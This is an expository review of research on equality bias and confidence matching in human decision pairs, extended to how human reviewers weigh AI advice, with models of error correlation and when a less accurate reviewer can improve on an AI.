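| Bets for money (UK) | 17 | 0.95 (p = 0.001) | 1.22 (p < 0.001) |

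Neither the running score nor the money removed the bias. The effects look larger in those two experiments, but the samples are too small and too different to conclude that they are. The stakes were also low, with an average bonus of £2.50, and part of the money depended on people's own answers.

This two-sided pattern matters for interpreting research on advice, which usually finds egocentric discounting, meaning that people give their own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants. Bang's first experiment shows the same result when averaged over everyone, since the best weight on the partner exceeded the fitted weight by 0.19 (p = 0.004). But splitting the pairs by ability shows that only the weaker members gave their own opinions too much weight.

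Some of that 0.19 probably comes from the scale of $\gamma$, because the same balance between two opinions becomes its reciprocal when the roles swap. If the weaker member's best $\gamma$ is 2, the better member's is about 0.5. If both use a $\gamma$ of 1, the weaker member's is too low by 1 and the better member's is too high by 0.5. On average they appear to discount their partners, although both weigh the two opinions equally.

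A statistical artefact could also produce something like equality bias. The researchers calculated the best weight afterwards from the same trials, so a member who had a lucky run would look better and be assigned too much weight. People who correctly ignored the luck would then seem to be weighting too equally. Bang argues that regression to the mean can't explain the results, partly because "better" and "weaker" describe a person's standing within the pair, not extremes of the whole sample. This isn't fully convincing, since luck can also decide who comes out ahead within a pair. The added-noise experiment is stronger evidence against the artefact, because the researchers identified the weaker member from an earlier session and then used noise to create a real gap in performance. Both members still showed the bias.

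### When equal weighting is reasonable

Equal weighting isn't always a mistake. As Bahrami and colleagues point out, people can't tell how good a partner's eyesight is from that partner's confidence on a trial, so a pair with no other information has no reason to favour either member.

Feedback takes a while to change this. Suppose one member is right on 75% of trials and the other on 65%. After 50 trials, the expected gap of 10 percentage points is hardly bigger than its standard error of 9 points, so a sensible person would still keep the weights close to equal. After 256 trials, the gap is about 2.5 times its standard error. Bang adds that equal weighting does little harm in everyday life, because people tend to associate with others of similar ability, and two people picked at random are more likely to be close in a skill than at opposite extremes.

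But this defence only works while the pair doesn't know who is better. Everyone in the four experiments learned after each trial who had been right, and the bias persisted even in the one that kept the score on the screen throughout. People had the information that would have justified unequal weights and didn't make enough use of it.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than it sounds. Only 11 pairs, all from Iran, saw the running score, and the researchers did not widen the gap in ability between partners. The pairs with added noise had a wide gap but had to keep score themselves. No experiment combined a wide gap, a visible score and large payments, so people might adjust properly if all three were present.

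### Possible causes

The cause of equality bias matters for AI oversight because a reviewer has little reason to worry about offending a model but can misjudge their own ability as easily as someone working with another person can. The evidence on what causes the bias is weak.

Bahrami, the senior author, suggested in the press release that people may not want sole responsibility for a group decision, because if both members have a say, they share the blame for mistakes. Bang proposes testing this by raising the penalty for errors relative to the reward for being right and seeing whether the bias grows. The experiments did not include that comparison. Errors cost money in the betting experiment, but it had no matching condition with a low penalty.

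People may also want to avoid conflict, as Bang and Frith suggest, or to avoid excluding anyone. On this view, a weaker member insists on being heard to stay relevant, and a better member gives way to seem considerate. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* (Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues, 2016) provides the most relevant evidence. Pairs searched a display for the odd item out. In one condition, both people answered privately and then discussed any disagreement. In the other, they negotiated a joint answer from the start, without answering privately. When the researchers secretly added noise to one member's display, the pairs who had first answered privately gave that member too much credit. Those who negotiated from the start let the more reliable member dominate, and their joint answers improved.

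The wish to keep the peace doesn't seem to fully explain why people weighted opinions equally, because they didn't do so while negotiating. The private answers may create the problem, because once both are on record, settling a disagreement means openly overruling someone. Whatever the cause, the result counts against the press release's description of equality bias as "a universal human trait", since the bias seems to depend a lot on the procedure.

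A third possible explanation is that people have poor insight into their own ability. The weaker members' fitted weights were further from the best ones than the better members' were (p < 0.001), and Bang connects this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that less competent people misjudge their competence more. But the reciprocal scale could produce much of this difference by itself, because a weight of 1 is further from the best weight for a weaker member than for a better one. The running-score experiment is also hard to explain by poor insight, because people could see their relative ability on the screen. The explanation would require that they saw the score and attributed it to luck.

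People may also show equality bias because they think equal influence is fair. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, cite work by Corfman and colleagues suggesting that people seek balanced influence in groups, and a study by Thomas and colleagues in which even young children preferred egalitarian groups. In the experiment with samples from Denmark, Iran and China, the bias didn't differ significantly between the countries, although a survey that Bang cites found large differences in trust. About 71% of people in Norway and Sweden, 52% in China and 11% in Iran agreed that most people can be trusted. A custom specific to one culture is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the bias. A norm shared by all three countries could be, but none of these studies measured what participants thought was fair.

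Bang's remaining suggestion is that partners start to express confidence alike, so their stated confidence no longer reflects the difference in their ability, but they might still take it at face value. In the first experiment, partners' average confidence was correlated across the 47 pairs (r = 0.51).

### Confidence matching

In confidence matching, two partners' average stated confidence levels drift toward each other. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* summarises the original experiments by Bang and others. People saw their partner's answer and confidence on a screen, and the computer took the more confident answer as the pair's. Partners' confidence ratings were more similar than when people worked alone, and the similarity was greater when they received feedback.

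Matching helps two people of similar ability because it makes their confidence ratings comparable. Suppose both are right 90% of the time, but one always reports confidence of at least 4 out of 5 and the other always reports 3 or less. The computer then always takes the more confident person's answer, so the pair is right 90% of the time. In the confidence-sharing model, they would be right about 96.5% of the time if they used the scale in the same way.

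When partners differ in ability, part of the difference in their average confidence shows who is more accurate, and confidence matching removes that information. In the earlier example, the partners are right 90% and 65% of the time on equally hard items, and together they reach 91% if both are calibrated. If the weaker partner exaggerates until both are equally confident on average (measured in log-odds), the weaker partner wins many more disagreements and the pair's accuracy falls to about 84%, well below the better partner's 90% alone. This assumes complete matching, which is an extreme case.

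Bang and colleagues found a similar crossover when they rescaled the ratings of 29 real pairs to a common scale, which they treat as equivalent to complete matching. The rescaling began to hurt performance when the weaker member had less than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

So confidence matching and equality bias make each other worse. Someone who ignores their partner's record has to rely on confidence to judge who is more likely to be right, and matching makes confidence less useful for that.

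### Do people feel surer, or only say so?

Friedemann and colleagues tested whether matching changes private confidence or only the public report. They ran two experiments, with 29 and 59 people. Each participant worked with an underconfident partner and an overconfident one, both right 80% of the time. The partners were computer programs that participants took for people. On a third of trials, participants could look at more evidence before committing to an answer. People usually want more evidence when they are unsure, so the researchers treated this choice as a sign of private confidence.

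In one session, participants received no feedback and made no joint decisions. Their stated confidence moved toward their partner's, and how often they looked for more evidence changed with it, which suggests that how sure they felt had also changed. In the other session, they received feedback, and the answer given with more confidence became the pair's joint decision. Stated confidence again moved toward the partner's, but how often participants looked for more evidence did not change. They seem to have adjusted their reports so that neither partner would dominate. The sessions differed in both feedback and joint decisions, so the experiments can't show which caused the difference in information-seeking.

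In *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect in the brain. Twelve people, and then 15 more in a preregistered replication, judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Here too, participants wrongly believed their computer partners were human. With a highly confident partner, they answered faster and became more confident, by about 1.4 points on a six-point scale in the first study and 0.5 in the replication. Their accuracy did not change, so the extra confidence gave the partner no information about who was right.

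Participants' pupils were larger between trials when the partner was unconfident. Pupil size tends to rise with uncertainty, and Esmaily and colleagues argue that it would not have changed if people were only imitating their partner's ratings. Exchanging confidence also altered an electrical signal, recorded from the scalp, that is associated with the build-up of evidence.

They explain this with a model in which two groups of neurons, one for each answer, race toward a threshold while inhibiting each other. The partner's confidence on the previous trial adds the same input to both groups. The winning group then reaches the threshold sooner and finishes further ahead, which represents higher confidence in the model. Accuracy stays the same because neither answer gets an advantage. When the researchers linked two simulated deciders this way, their confidence converged, but it did not without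 the link.

These two studies are hard to reconcile. Esmaily and colleagues found evidence that felt confidence changes when they gave feedback and used the more confident answer as the joint decision, but Friedemann and colleagues found no sign of a private change under those conditions. Esmaily and colleagues' evidence is suggestive at best because, as they acknowledge, pupil size also responds to effort, surprise and arousal. It is much better established that people's stated confidence changes than why it changes.

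### Were the partners alike to begin with?

A correlation between partners' confidence doesn't prove that either influenced the other. Two students from the same university might have similar habits, and both members of a pair see the same displays, some of which are harder than others. The 0.51 correlation in Bang's first experiment is open to this objection.

Experiments with computer partners address much of the concern that apparent confidence matching only reflects people's own habits. Friedemann and colleagues paired each person with both an underconfident and an overconfident partner, so the person's habits can't explain why their ratings differed between the two. Esmaily and colleagues also shuffled the pairings in their data and found stronger matching in the real pairs than random pairing would produce.

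*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* tests the objection with real pairs. The researchers screened 1,189 people for trait confidence, a stable tendency to be sure of one's answers, and formed 105 pairs. A third of these combined a high-confidence person with a low-confidence one. In the screening tests, people in the all-low pairs had averaged 54% confidence, and people in the all-high pairs 83%. Everyone answered general knowledge questions and rated their confidence both before and after contact with their partner. Depending on the condition, partners either saw each other's answers and ratings or talked until they agreed.

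The 2026 experiment found rapid matching under both kinds of contact. It compared ratings of the same question before and after contact, so two people who were merely alike from the start would show no convergence. However, two people who have just shared what they know about a question should end up about equally sure of the answer, even if neither has changed how they use the scale. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contact makes confidence converge on a given question, but the studies with computer partners remain better evidence for a drift across many questions.

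Confidence matching predicted gains in accuracy only when partners saw each other's confidence ratings. But talking helped the mixed pairs more, raising their accuracy by 10.3 percentage points over their individual answers, compared with 4.6 points for seeing the ratings. The sizes of these gains are uncertain, because the researchers cut each test from 22 questions to 10 after finding the scores unreliable, and the talking condition always came after the ratings condition. But people who talk can also explain why they believe an answer, which a confidence rating doesn't show.

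## How people weigh an AI partner

In human pairs, the weaker member gives too little weight to their partner's opinion, and the better member gives too much. A reviewer who treated an AI the same way would give its judgment about half the weight, whether the model was far better or far worse at the task. But reviewers don't need to spare a model's feelings, and they have expectations about machines that they don't have about strangers, so they may make a different error.

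### Telling three errors apart

The best weights for independent estimates are proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so an AI whose errors are half as large as the reviewer's should get 0.8 of the total weight, and one whose errors are twice as large should get 0.2.

Plotting the weight a reviewer gives the AI against the weight it deserves distinguishes three errors. Accurate weighting follows the diagonal. Equality bias produces a flat line near 0.5 because the weight doesn't change with ability. Egocentric discounting produces a line that rises with ability but stays below the diagonal, because the reviewer favors their own opinion. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the reviewer would have done better alone. A reviewer who does this habitually has a line above the diagonal. The table uses a shift of 0.3 above or below the diagonal as an example.

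| Weight the AI deserves | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equality bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Egocentric discounting | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Over-reliance | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose a study uses one strong AI that should get a weight of 0.8, and people give it 0.5. That could be equality bias or egocentric discounting. If the AI is weak and should get 0.2, a weight of 0.5 could be equality bias or over-reliance. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a single ability gap, however many people take part. They need at least two gaps, ideally one where the AI should get more than 0.5 and one where it should get less.

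A line that is neither flat nor diagonal is harder to interpret, because slow learning also flattens it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Their beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who ended one task rating the AI 10 points higher started the next one rating it 3 to 4 points higher.

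If people start out thinking that every AI deserves a weight of 0.5 and get halfway to the correct weights, they will give 0.35 to an AI that deserves 0.2 and 0.65 to one that deserves 0.8. They haven't yet learned how good each AI is, but their weights look like a mild equality bias. Researchers can only tell incomplete learning from equality bias if they also ask people how accurate they think the AI is.

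The deserved weight also depends on whether the AI and the reviewer make the same mistakes. For the AI whose errors are half as large as the reviewer's, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the deserved weight from 0.8 to 1. A researcher who assumed the errors were independent would then mistake the reviewer's correct deference to the AI for over-reliance.

When answers are yes or no, the only sign of how much weight a reviewer gives the AI is how often the reviewer yields when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models these decisions and finds that a reviewer should lean neither way when the two are about equally accurate, and toward accepting advice when the AI is more accurate. For example, suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the reviewer can tell good advice from bad moderately well (a d′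 of 1), accuracy peaks at 83.2% when the reviewer yields on about 73% of disagreements. An equally skilled reviewer who leans neither way yields on 55% and reaches 82.3%. With a gap this small between reviewer and model, treating the AI as an equal lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Are the causes of equality bias present with a machine?

The argument that equality bias carries over to AI has four premises:

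1. People who decide together give both opinions nearly equal weight despite a known difference in ability.
2. Something causes this, such as a wish to share responsibility, avoid conflict or be fair, poor insight into one's own ability, or confidence matching.
3. The same cause is present when the partner is an AI.
4. Nothing specific to machines pushes the weights elsewhere.

The 2015 experiments support the first premise, at least for the contrast task. But nobody knows which of the suggested causes is responsible, so the third premise has to be checked for each.

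Social causes are the easiest to test, because researchers can change what people believe about a partner and keep everything else the same. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, did this with a task in which 91 dots flashed one after another and people marked where the first had appeared. They then saw a partner's mark and, on alternate trials, moved their own mark toward it or watched the partner revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance they moved. The partner was always a program, which on average moved half of the way toward the participant's mark in one part of the session and only 7% in the other.

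Thirty people believed that this partner was human. They moved further toward it, by about 0.065 on average, when it had been moving toward them (p = 0.0003), although its accuracy stayed the same throughout. Another 30 people knew that it was a computer and did not significantly reciprocate its influence (p = 0.11). Most of them moved slightly less toward it when it had been moving toward them. Yet they gave it more weight overall, 0.42 compared with 0.34 among those who believed it was human (p = 0.04).

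This counts against the third premise to the extent that equality bias comes from social norms, because people stopped following one such norm, returning influence, when they thought their partner was a machine. It isn't decisive, since people could stop returning influence and still give equal weight. The experiment also can't show equality bias directly. The program's errors imitated those of ten earlier participants, so the accurate weight for its opinion was about 0.5, the same as equal weight. Both groups discounted their partner's opinion, but the group with the computer did so less.

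People who thought their partner was a computer still rated their own performance lower when it had mostly ignored them, as did people who thought it was a person.

Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, ran a similar experiment with a much better partner. Fifty people estimated the distance between two flashes on a screen. Half thought their partner was a computer. The other half first met iCub, a humanoid robot that greeted them, waved and followed their faces with its gaze. They believed they were working with it from another room. In both groups, the same program generated the partner's answers, and it was more accurate than any participant.

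People gave the computer a weight of 0.26 and the robot 0.35, both well below 0.5 (p < 0.001 for each). Neither group returned influence the way people do with human partners. Zonca and colleagues suggest, though, that people were polite to the robot. When the robot deferred to them a lot, people's own estimates got worse, which the researchers took as a sign that they had lost confidence in it, but they didn't openly follow it less. This inference is rather indirect because it rests on a mismatch between two measures.

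The two experiments can't show how a computer's ability affects the weight people give it, because their tasks and samples differed and neither comparison replaces an experiment that varies ability. People gave a weight of 0.42 to a computer that deserved about half and 0.26 to one that deserved more, but it is unlikely that they trust machines less as the machines improve. The 2021 study also had no group with a human partner, so it can't show whether people would have given a human partner more weight.

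The study's participants also did not know about the gap in ability, and equality bias requires that knowledge. They never received feedback, and they rated their own accuracy at 6.3 out of 10 and the computer's at 5.5. The lower they rated the computer relative to themselves, the less they followed it. Poor insight into one's own ability therefore seems to be as much of a problem with a machine partner as with a human one, but here it produced egocentric discounting, in which people give their own judgment too much weight.

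People may not extend a fairness norm to machines. In *Competent but Rigid* (2023), a study of AI in group decisions, several participants did not want an AI to be their equal in the group even if the technology became very good. These are the stated opinions of a few people, who might still weigh an AI's answers equally in practice.

The evidence is mixed on whether people weigh a partner's input differently because they believe the partner is a machine. *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024) found that people changed their answers more often, and were less confident, with a supposed machine partner than with a supposed human one of the same accuracy, but it tested only 14 people. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) had 295 participants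 judge whether faces were real or computer-generated. They followed AI guidance on an average of 48.4 of 80 faces and human guidance on 46.9, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.37).

The guidance was right exactly half the time, so it deserved no weight. Someone who ignored it would have agreed with it on 40 of the 80 faces on average, whatever their skill. Participants agreed slightly more often than that, so they gave a little undeserved weight to both sources. They agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude from this that participants used the guidance strategically, but people who ignored it and were right on 67% of faces, the baseline from an earlier study, would show a slightly larger difference.

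### The confidence people read into an AI

Models often give an answer without a confidence level, so the reviewer has to guess it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on these guesses. In most of them, participants watched a person or a machine choose between two options and rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers generated the choices and response times in the same way for both, so any difference in the ratings had to come from what participants believed about the agent.

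| Task and agents | Machine | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a faint pattern; robot with human-like behaviour | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Same task; both agents behave like a machine | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Same task; "computer algorithm" instead of robot | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Which country has the larger or smaller population? | 63.2 | 59.1 |

The fifth experiment measured advice-taking instead of perceived confidence, and participants changed their answers more often after advice from an algorithm than after advice from a person. In the sixth, where the agents named the emotion on a face, participants attributed about the same confidence to the algorithm and the person overall.

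In the seventh experiment, people first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both equally accurate, but people still attributed more confidence to the one that had started out better (58.9 compared with 55.1). This is good evidence that beliefs about accuracy influence how much confidence people attribute to an algorithm.

In the confidence-sharing model, the more confident partner wins a disagreement, so the outcome can depend on how confident the reviewer thinks the other partner is. Suppose a reviewer whose own confidence is 50 on this scale disagrees with an answer. At the averages from the first experiment, the reviewer would rate the partner's confidence at 46 if the answer came from a person and 54 if it came from a robot. The reviewer would therefore overrule the person but yield to the robot on the same evidence. If the reviewer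 overestimated the AI's confidence like this on every item, the point at which they yield would shift in the AI's favor.

The shift is an error only if the AI is no better than a person would be, because someone who knows that a model is more accurate should also expect it to be more confident on average. A second result in the same data is more worrying for oversight. People seem to expect a machine's confidence to depend less on how hard the item is, which would make it harder for them to guess which of its answers are unreliable. In the first experiment, the confidence people attributed to a person rose by 0.78 points for each step that made the task easier, but by only 0.43 points for the robot. The second experiment showed a similar difference (1.32 and 0.64).

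They also took fast responses as a sign of confidence, slightly more so for the robot. A language model's speed may have little to do with how likely its answer is to be right, so a reviewer who relied on speed could easily be misled.

The size of the effect warrants caution for two reasons. The overestimate was largest at the start and shrank as people watched the robot work. Colombatto and Fleming preregistered the experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, and people's beliefs about what AI can do have probably changed since.

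### Reviewers' confidence drifts toward the AI's

Seeing an AI's stated confidence can change how sure people are of their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported 80.4% confidence on average, while the participants were right about 64% of the time.

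People's average confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's while they worked with it (an effect of 0.42 standard deviations). During the last 40 questions it was still closer to the AI's than at the start, though the effect had weakened to 0.30. Among people who learned after each question whether they had been right, the lasting effect was not significant (p = 0.09). The shift did not differ significantly between people who used the AI as an adviser, people whose joint answer came from whichever of the two was more confident, and people who only watched the AI decide.

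Confidence matching, one suggested cause of equality bias, therefore seems to occur with machines too, except that only the human adjusts. Most participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, which was at 80%, so moving toward its level took them further from their actual accuracy. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (r = 0.17, p = 0.005), but this relationship was no longer detectable once they had worked with the AI. If a weak reviewer becomes as confident as a strong model, the reviewer has one less reason to defer to it.

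There is some doubt about the cause because everyone worked with the same AI and no group answered all 120 questions without seeing the AI's confidence. Practice might have raised the confidence of people who started low, and some of the drops among those who started high might have been due to chance.

When the AI was an adviser, people ended up agreeing with it on at least 62% of the questions where they had first disagreed. If the two made errors independently, the AI was right on about 69% of those questions, so someone who knew only the track records should have yielded every time. Because only one gap in ability was tested, the result fits a mild form of either equality bias or egocentric discounting.

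### Radiologists who underweight an AI

The best evidence on professionals comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

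Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. By contrast, seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without the AI. In the version that fits best, the radiologists' final belief is

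$$\text{final log-odds} = 0.26 \times \text{AI's evidence} + 0.88 \times \text{own log-odds}$$

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. Both numbers would be 1 for someone who correctly combined two independent sources.

In the earlier example, a reviewer is 70% sure that a claim is inaccurate, and a model rates it accurate with 80% confidence. If their evidence is independent, the reviewer should conclude that the claim has a 63% chance of being accurate. A reviewer who used the radiologists' weights would put the chance at about 40% and overrule the model.

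The radiologists underweighted the AI's prediction, but they also treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. This second error explains why the AI sometimes made them worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who only underweights the AI still gains from it, just less than they could.

Suppose a condition occurs in 10% of patients and the AI reports 30%. On its own, that is a reason to raise one's estimate. But if a radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow and knows that the AI usually reports 60% for images like this one, the 30% should lower the estimate. When the AI reported between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the correct calculation would have lowered them.

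The weight of 0.26 probably exaggerates how much they neglected the AI. It applies to evidence calculated as if the two readings were independent, and anyone who knows the readings overlap should discount that evidence somewhat. When the formula corrects for the overlap, the weight on the AI is 0.25 or 0.53, depending on whether the correction also uses the patient's other conditions. Both corrected versions fit the data less well but still show underweighting.

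The radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own, which is closer to egocentric discounting than to equality bias. They also misjudged how much the AI's evidence overlapped with theirs. Ignorance of the AI's record probably doesn't explain these results, because the radiologists had read about its performance, seen 50 example cases and mostly thought it accurate. However, the AI was a 2019 academic model, and radiologists might weigh a current one differently.

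### An experiment that would fill the gap

A limited search found no repeat of the 2015 equality-bias design with an AI partner. In such a repeat, people could first do the contrast task alone so that researchers can measure their sensitivity. Each person would then work with three versions of a program, with a third, the same and three times the person's sensitivity. The best rule multiplies each party's confidence $z$ by that party's sensitivity, so the three versions should get a quarter, a half and three quarters of the total weight. The program would have to report confidence the same way throughout, because adapting to its partner would add confidence matching from its side.

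Half the participants would believe the program was a person, and the other half would know it was an AI. Everyone would see the right answer after each trial and a running score for both partners. None of the 2015 experiments combined a wide ability gap with a visible score, as this one would. Every 50 trials, participants would also estimate how often they and their partner were right.

If the line were flat whether the partner was labelled a person or an AI, and people's estimates of accuracy followed the real gap, equality bias would carry over to AI. If the line were flat with a supposed person but steeper with an AI, that would suggest social causes. If people underestimated the gap in accuracy, slow learning would be the more likely explanation, and showing reviewers a model's track record more clearly might help.

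The study would need more than 30 people per label. Mahmoodi and colleagues had that many in 2018, and a difference of 0.08 in average weight only just reached significance. The new study should also include a condition in which the participant makes every final decision, as a human overseer usually does.

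## When a human reviewer can improve on the AI alone

A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI can still improve on it, because the two may make errors on different items. The more their errors overlap, the closer the reviewer's ability must be to the AI's. The two-observer model from the dyad research can estimate how close it must be if a term for the overlap is added.

### The two-observer model with shared errors

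Let $s_1$ be the AI's sensitivity and $s_2$ the reviewer's, with $s_1 > s_2$. As before, each party's confidence $z$ scatters around $c \cdot s$ with a standard deviation of 1. We now add the error correlation $\rho$, which is the correlation between the two parties' scatter. If a blurry image or a misleading phrase pushes both toward the same wrong answer, $\rho$ is positive.

Suppose the pair adds the two $z$ values with equal weight. The sum has a mean of $c(s_1+s_2)$ and a variance of $2(1+\rho)$, which is larger than before because shared noise doesn't cancel out. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

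$$\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

and it exceeds the AI's own sensitivity when

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1} > \sqrt{2(1+\rho)}-1$$

With independent errors, this is the familiar threshold of 0.41. It rises to 0.61 at a correlation of 0.3 and to 0.73 at 0.5.

To find the best weighting, take the reviewer's $z_2$ and subtract the part that the AI's $z_1$ already predicts, which is $\rho z_1$. The remainder is unrelated to the AI's noise. It has a mean of $c(s_2-\rho s_1)$ and a variance of $1-\rho^2$. For unrelated pieces of evidence, squared sensitivities add up:

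$$s_{\text{joint}}^2 = s_1^2 + \frac{(s_2-\rho s_1)^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1 s_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The fraction after $s_1^2$ is the reviewer's contribution, which is zero when $\rho = s_2/s_1$. So a reviewer with half the AI's sensitivity adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5, however well the pair weights the two opinions.

Suppose that at a given level of difficulty, the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer, who has 0.7 times the AI's sensitivity, is right 81.5% of the time.

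| Error correlation | Lowest ratio at which equal weighting helps | Accuracy with equal weighting | Accuracy with best weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.41 | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 88.1% | 90.0% |

In the row for 0.5, the AI's value of $c \cdot s$ is 1.28 and the reviewer's is 0.90. Equal weighting gives $(1.28+0.90)/\sqrt{3} = 1.26$, or 89.6% accuracy, slightly worse than the AI alone. Under the best weighting, the reviewer's unshared signal is $0.90 - 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.26$. This adds $0.26^2/0.75 = 0.09$ to the AI's $1.28^2$, and the square root of the total is 1.32, or 90.6%. With this much overlap, an ideal reviewer improves the AI's accuracy by about half a percentage point.

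If the correlation rises above $s_2/s_1$, the formula gives the reviewer a negative weight, and the best achievable accuracy starts to rise again. The reviewer's impression then mostly reflects noise that both parties share, so subtracting it removes some of that noise from the AI's signal. The radiologists were in a similar position when an AI report of 30% should have lowered their estimate. Using a negative weight requires exact knowledge of both sensitivities and the correlation, which a reviewer is unlikely to have.

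Not knowing how good the AI is becomes a problem well before that point. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can be certain of gaining from an AI of unknown quality. The weight that the AI deserves is proportional to its sensitivity minus $\rho$ times the person's. If $\rho$ is zero or negative, this weight is positive for any AI with some ability, so giving it a little weight is safe. If $\rho$ is positive, the person has to be sure that the AI's sensitivity is more than $\rho$ times their own. Byun and Wilder measure the gain against the person alone, not against the better of the two.

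Byun and Wilder found that people's errors were positively correlated with GPT-5's, at 0.22 for predicting the results of social science experiments and 0.96 for forecasting events. The second figure probably overstates how similarly people and the model think, because both errors are measured from the same yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Telling the model to argue against the usual view reduced the correlation to −0.34 for the experiments and 0.50 for the events. No other prompt produced a negative correlation.

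The model of Amin and colleagues, in which people neglect the overlap, supports the same conclusion. As the overlap grows, the range of AI ability in which a person and an AI can do better together than either could alone shrinks, with a higher minimum and a lower maximum.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a threshold of error correlation above which no rule based on confidence can beat the better party. The threshold isn't usable, because for two parties who are each right 80% of the time, their formula gives 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1, and their text gives 0.8. They describe the formula as an approximation for accuracies near chance, but they apply it at 80%. In the two-observer model, two equally good parties can do better together than alone at any error correlation below 1.

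### How much human and AI errors overlap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) give the human-AI version of the correlated-error formula in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs, without the people ever seeing the networks' answers.

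The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These correlations are between the model's underlying scores, so they correspond to $\rho$. For two equally good parties, the best joint sensitivity is $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$ times that of either alone. The second party therefore adds about 20% to sensitivity at a correlation of 0.4 and about 8% at 0.7. When the formula is extended to unequal parties, a network with only 79% of a person's sensitivity would help that person as much as a second, equally good person would.

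This explains why Steyvers and colleagues could find a benefit from networks that were worse than people, and from people who were worse than networks. But they define complementarity as a mixed pair beating both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which differs from the definition in most oversight research. Meeting their definition isn't enough to justify giving a reviewer a say, because that decision depends on whether the mixed pair beats its better member working alone. Even by their definition, the person and the network had to be fairly close in accuracy, and pairs that included AlexNet, a weak network, sometimes did worse than two people.

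Confidence helped the model choose between the person's answer and the network's. On the most distorted photographs, the combined answer was right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the two answers. Adding the network's confidence raised this to 70.7%, and adding the person's confidence rating as well raised it to 72.2%. Correcting for typical confusions between categories brought it to 74.8%.

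In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced this model with a much simpler one. It multiplies each party's answer by that party's confidence and uses logistic regression to learn one weight per party from items with known answers. Because the regression fits all the weights together, it gives less weight to a party that mostly repeats another. The new model worked slightly better than the original on the photographs.

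They then used it on a task where language models outperform experts. Each item shows a neuroscience abstract with its real results and a version with altered results, and the task is to pick the real one. The answers came from 171 neuroscience experts and three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each model's confidence was the difference in how predictable the two versions were to it.

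Adding a human improved every team of one, two or three language models (p < 0.0001), although the humans were less accurate than the models. A model also gained more from a human partner than from another model. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, teams with a human no longer did reliably better than teams of models (p = 0.36). On the distorted photographs, removing confidence made no difference to the human-AI teams. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the networks, which reported high confidence for nearly everything, so their ratings added little useful information to the regression.

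The result shows that a less accurate human can help a more accurate AI, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers chose test items on which the models were only slightly more accurate than people, and did not use the best models available, because they expected people to add little to a much better AI. Their regression also has to be trained on items with known answers.

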